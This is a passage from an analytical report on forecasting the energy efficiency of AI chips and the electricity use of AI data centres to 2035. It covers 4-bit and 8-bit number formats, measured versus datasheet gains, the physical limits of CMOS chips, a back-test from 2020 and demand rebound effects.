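Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only eight magnitudes between 0 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale factor, so the format takes about 4.5 bits per value. A 2-bit format would have only four possible codes. Even if the two remaining halvings, to 2 bits and then to 1, each doubled efficiency, the total gain would be fourfold. Spread over ten years, that is 15 percent a year, with no further gains from halving after that.

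Developers can already train large models mostly in 4 bits. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an 8-bit version. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did worse on coding, scoring 56.7 percent against 59.5 percent. NVIDIA later used 4-bit training for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens. At three points during training, NVIDIA switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and continued training it. The 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, was on average less than 0.4 percent higher than the copies'.

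Neither model was trained entirely in 4 bits. NVIDIA kept about 15 percent of the layers in higher precision, along with other sensitive parts such as those that handle attention. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found that some higher precision is still necessary. When they used 4 bits in all layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that weaker methods often looked better than the best one early in training, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Short tests are therefore poor evidence that a new format will work at full scale.

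The measured savings are much smaller than the datasheets suggest. Nvidia lists 4-bit arithmetic as four to six times as fast as 16-bit on its Blackwell chips, but *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a paper on a small language model, reports that 4-bit training was only about 20 percent faster overall. If the arithmetic ran four times as fast, a 20 percent gain would mean that only about 22 percent of the original running time was sped up. The developers also switched back to 16 bits for roughly the last quarter of the training data.

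Inference shows a similar gap. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same models in 28 matched pairs. The 8-bit versions used 27 percent less GPU energy, a 1.37-fold efficiency gain instead of the theoretical twofold gain, and their scores barely changed. For the largest Llama 3 model, *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports a saving of about 30 percent. The saving can disappear when a server handles few requests at once. In tests with 8 to 16 simultaneous requests, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that 8-bit models could use up to 56 percent more energy than 16-bit ones, probably because the small workload left more of the chip's 8-bit capacity idle.

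Four-bit inference is also in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained its model to tolerate 4-bit rounding in the expert layers, which hold much of its data, and runs those weights in 4 bits. Rounding the activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it runs, is harder. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small Qwen model that solved 87.8 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition when run in 16 bits. Simple rounding of weights and activations to 4 bits cut its score to 58.9 percent, while an established method for protecting important weights kept it at 80.0 percent. On Rubin, the paper's own 4-bit method multiplied matrices 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, including the time to convert the activations.

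| Change of format | Gain on datasheets | Measured gain | Quantity measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 8 bits, inference on H100s | 2 times | 1.27 times | GPU energy |
| 16 to 8 bits, inference with Llama 3 405B | 2 times | about 1.4 times | energy per token |
| 16 to 4 bits, matrix multiplication on Rubin | 8.75 times | 1.7–3.1 times | speed |
| 16 to 4 bits, training Dory1.0-4B | 4–6 times | about 1.2 times | speed |

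The last two rows show speedups, which equal efficiency gains only if power stays the same. Software for 4-bit arithmetic is new and will probably improve. For now, a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 is a better estimate than 2 for moving inference from 16 to 8 bits.

Better memory and optical links between chips could bring gains, but a forecaster should count them only after someone has measured the saving on a working system. For example, *The 1/W Law* (2026) estimates that a B200 produces 2.8 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 in the same 16-bit format, partly because the B200's larger memory lets a server handle 58 long requests at once instead of 22. But the B200's power in this estimate is projected rather than measured, with an error of 15 percent either way.

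### How long repeatable gains can last

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how efficient conventional chips could ever become. (CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips.) They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here Q is the energy per transistor switch, N the number of switches per operation, C the capacitance per metre of wire, L the wire length per switch and V the voltage. For a 4-bit operation they assume 30 to 3,000 switches. The low figure comes from a simple 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time, and the high figure allows for control circuits. They vary voltage from 0.1 to 0.6 volts and wire length from 12.5 to 190 nanometres. In the middle of these ranges, transistors and wires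 use about the same energy.

Ho and colleagues draw values at random from all the ranges and get a central estimate of 4,700 trillion 4-bit operations per joule. They divide by 16 to convert to 16-bit operations, using the square rule for multiplications, which gives about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, and EPRI summarises the range as 50- to 1,000-fold.

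The table shows how many years each constant rate would take to use up this room, counting from the H100's release in 2022.

| Annual rate | 50-fold | 200-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 109 | 142 |
| 15% | 28 | 38 | 49 |
| 25% | 18 | 24 | 31 |
| 40% | 12 | 16 | 21 |

At 25 percent a year, chips would reach the central estimate of the ceiling around 2046, so the ceiling is a weak argument for a low rate before 2035. It is a better argument against a constant high rate. At 40 percent a year, efficiency would rise 79-fold in the thirteen years to 2035, and chips would already have passed the low end of the estimated range for the ceiling.

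The estimate is optimistic because its wire lengths cover only the arithmetic unit and not the longer routes to memory. The division by 16 is also debatable, because real chips have gained much less than that from using fewer bits. So the B200 could still improve about 130-fold in 16-bit arithmetic but about 520-fold in 4-bit. The ceiling doesn't apply to analog chips, chips that compute inside their memory, or reversible circuits, which recover some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat.

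Progress in chip efficiency will probably slow before it reaches any ceiling. Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap that expects the spacing between transistor gates to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and they found no real fall in the capacitance of wires between 2007 and 2022. Mamaluy and colleagues estimate that a switch needs at least about 0.4 attojoules to work reliably, roughly a hundredth of what today's best transistors use. They also describe a US government roadmap that aims for a 100-fold efficiency gain in ten years, or 58 percent a year, but they argue that better digital switches alone can't reach that goal. The 58 percent rate is a research target and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

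### A back-test from 2020

A forecaster in 2020 could have known four of the eight chips used for the trend fits above: the P100, V100, TPU v3 and A100. Fitting a line to the logarithms of their efficiencies gives a rate of 68 percent a year in 16-bit arithmetic. Without the P100, which lacked matrix circuits, the rate is 25 percent. The table compares both predictions with the efficiencies of the later chips, in trillions of 16-bit operations per joule.

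| Chip | Actual | Predicted at 25% | Error | Predicted at 68% | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2022 | 1.41 | 1.29 | −9% | 3.5 | 2.5 times too high |
| B200, 2024 | 2.25 | 2.04 | −9% | 10.3 | 4.6 times too high |
| Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | 1.79 | 2.46 | +37% | 15.9 | 8.9 times too high |
| Rubin, 2026 | 2.22 | 3.18 | +43% | 29 | 13 times too high |

The 25 percent rate works well for four years but does not predict the stall in 16-bit efficiency that follows. Overestimating efficiency by 43 percent means underestimating the electricity needed for a given amount of computation by 30 percent.

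The forecast's early success was partly luck. The 90 percent interval for the rate, based on only three chips, runs from about 4 to 50 percent a year, so the data alone could not have ruled out most of the rates forecasters use today.

Predictions for the best format are much less accurate. Before 2020 the best floating-point format on these chips was 16-bit, so the trend is again 25 percent a year and doesn't account for the move to 8 and 4 bits. If the analyst includes the A100's 4-bit integer arithmetic, the fitted rate rises to 108 percent a year. The last two columns of the next table use the 25 percent trend but double its prediction each time the number of bits halves.

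| Chip and best floating-point format | Actual | Trend without integers | Trend with integers | Trend plus doublings | Error with doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 2.83 | 1.29 | 15.5 | 2.6 | −9% |
| B200, 4-bit | 9.00 | 2.04 | 71 | 8.2 | −9% |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 10.7 | 2.46 | 131 | 9.8 | −8% |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 19.4 | 3.18 | 309 | 12.7 | −35% |

The first trend's prediction for Rubin is too low by a factor of six, and the second's is too high by a factor of 16. Treating each format change as a separate step cuts the error to 35 percent. A forecaster in 2020 would still have had to guess when each format would arrive. All these figures are also peak speeds at rated power. But the test is good evidence for the second step of the procedure, which is to forecast one-time gains as dated events rather than include them in the annual rate.

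### A worked forecast to 2030 and 2035

The IEA's figures imply that AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025. Suppose their computation grows by 60 percent a year until 2030 and by 30 percent a year from then until 2035. These growth rates are only illustrative. Electricity use is then

E = 155 TWh × growth in computation / (product of the yearly efficiency factors × F)

where F is the total of any one-off gains, and each yearly factor is 1 plus that year's rate for the installed base.

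The declining path starts at 27 percent, the 16-bit trend up to the B200, and falls by two percentage points a year to 9 percent in 2035. The 2035 rate is close to what smaller transistors alone might contribute. The table leaves out one-off gains, so F is 1.

| Efficiency path | Electricity in 2030 | Electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1,270 TWh | 3,700 TWh |
| 15% a year | 810 TWh | 1,490 TWh |
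| 25% a year | 530 TWh | 650 TWh |
| 40% a year | 300 TWh | 210 TWh |
| 27% falling to 9% | 580 TWh | 1,170 TWh |

Forecast electricity use under the lowest constant rate is 4 times that under the highest in 2030, and 18 times in 2035. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, electricity use falls after 2030 even though computation still grows by 30 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, AI would need roughly a tenth of the world's electricity by 2035.

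The declining path averages 23 percent a year to 2030 and 18 percent to 2035. Its result is close to that of a constant 25 percent in 2030 but 80 percent higher by 2035. An 18 percent rate is therefore defensible for a ten-year forecast that needs a single number, even if chips are expected to improve faster in the next few years. Coroamă and colleagues decline to project server efficiency more than five years ahead because the uncertainty is too great, so the values after 2030 are best read as a scenario.

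The same calculation can include a one-off gain. If all the work moved from 16 to 8 bits by 2030 and efficiency rose by the measured factor of 1.37, the declining path would give 420 TWh in that year, or 290 TWh with the theoretical factor of 2. A forecaster who used these gains to justify a higher annual rate after 2030 would be assuming that the same switch could happen again.

### When efficiency raises demand

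The forecast above assumes the same computation at every efficiency rate. To relax this, suppose that each 1 percent rise in efficiency leads to ε percent more computation. For a total efficiency gain G, electricity use then changes by a factor of

G^(ε − 1)

Five years of 25 percent annual gains give a G of 3.05. If ε is 0, electricity use falls to 33 percent of what it would have been without the gains. If ε is 0.5, it falls only to 57 percent. If ε is 1, the gains save no electricity, and if ε is above 1, they increase electricity use.

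The right value of ε depends on what limits AI companies. If the limit is cost, ε is probably small, because electricity is a small part of the total. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Doubling its efficiency would cut the combined cost by less than 5 percent, which is unlikely to change demand much. If the limit is the supply of power, ε is close to 1, because an operator with a fixed grid connection will use all the power it can supply, whichever chips it buys. New chips often also have a lower purchase price per operation. This may raise demand more than the savings on electricity do, but the effect belongs in the forecast of computation.

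Demand can also outgrow efficiency for reasons unrelated to better chips. In *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, Garland and Heneghan (2026) modelled the electricity used by language models at a university with 20,000 students. If the university actively supports AI use, the models need 53.9 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 2026. In a scenario for 2030 with heavy use of AI agents, they would need 287.4 MWh at today's efficiency. Efficiency would have to rise 5.3-fold in four years, or 52 percent a year, to keep electricity use level. Keeping it at 17.3 MWh, the researchers' estimate of typical use in 2026, would require an almost 17-fold gain, or about 100 percent a year.

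These required rates cover the whole service, including software and models, so they aren't a target for chips. Because Garland and Heneghan chose the growth in use independently of efficiency, their results don't measure ε, but they do show that a high efficiency rate alone is no reason to expect electricity use to fall.

### The case for and against a low rate

The best argument for a low rate is that several sources of past gains are weakening at once. The efficiency of Nvidia's chips at 16-bit precision has stalled, number formats can be halved only a few more times, and smaller transistors add only about 10 to 13 percent a year by the foundries' own claims.

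Tests on real models can also show less progress than datasheets. In *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), the B200 ran language models 1.57 to 1.59 times as fast as the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, when both used the same format. At their rated powers of 1,000 and 700 watts, that is only 10 to 11 percent more work per joule. The chips may not have drawn their rated power, so this is weaker evidence than an energy measurement.

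A low rate can also be a deliberate safety margin. A grid operator that underestimates demand may face shortages, so it has a reason to plan for slower efficiency gains than it expects. But customers may then pay for power plants and lines that nobody needs. A forecast is clearer if it uses the most likely rate and shows the low rate as a separate case.

Assuming a low rate would have produced poor forecasts, even with the recent stall. A forecaster in 2020 who started from the A100 and assumed gains of 5 percent a year would have predicted less than half of Rubin's 16-bit efficiency, and so more than twice the electricity Rubin needs for the same work. At 10 percent a year, the electricity estimate would have been 55 percent too high. Both errors would have been larger for work that moved to 8 or 4 bits.

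A constant 5 percent a year is hard to justify for new chips, because it would require both that design gains stop and that new nodes save no energy in wires. Rates of 10 to 13 percent are plausible for 16-bit work. A forecast for all AI computing makes more sense if it reaches such rates gradually, because operators are still replacing older chips and many customers have yet to switch formats.
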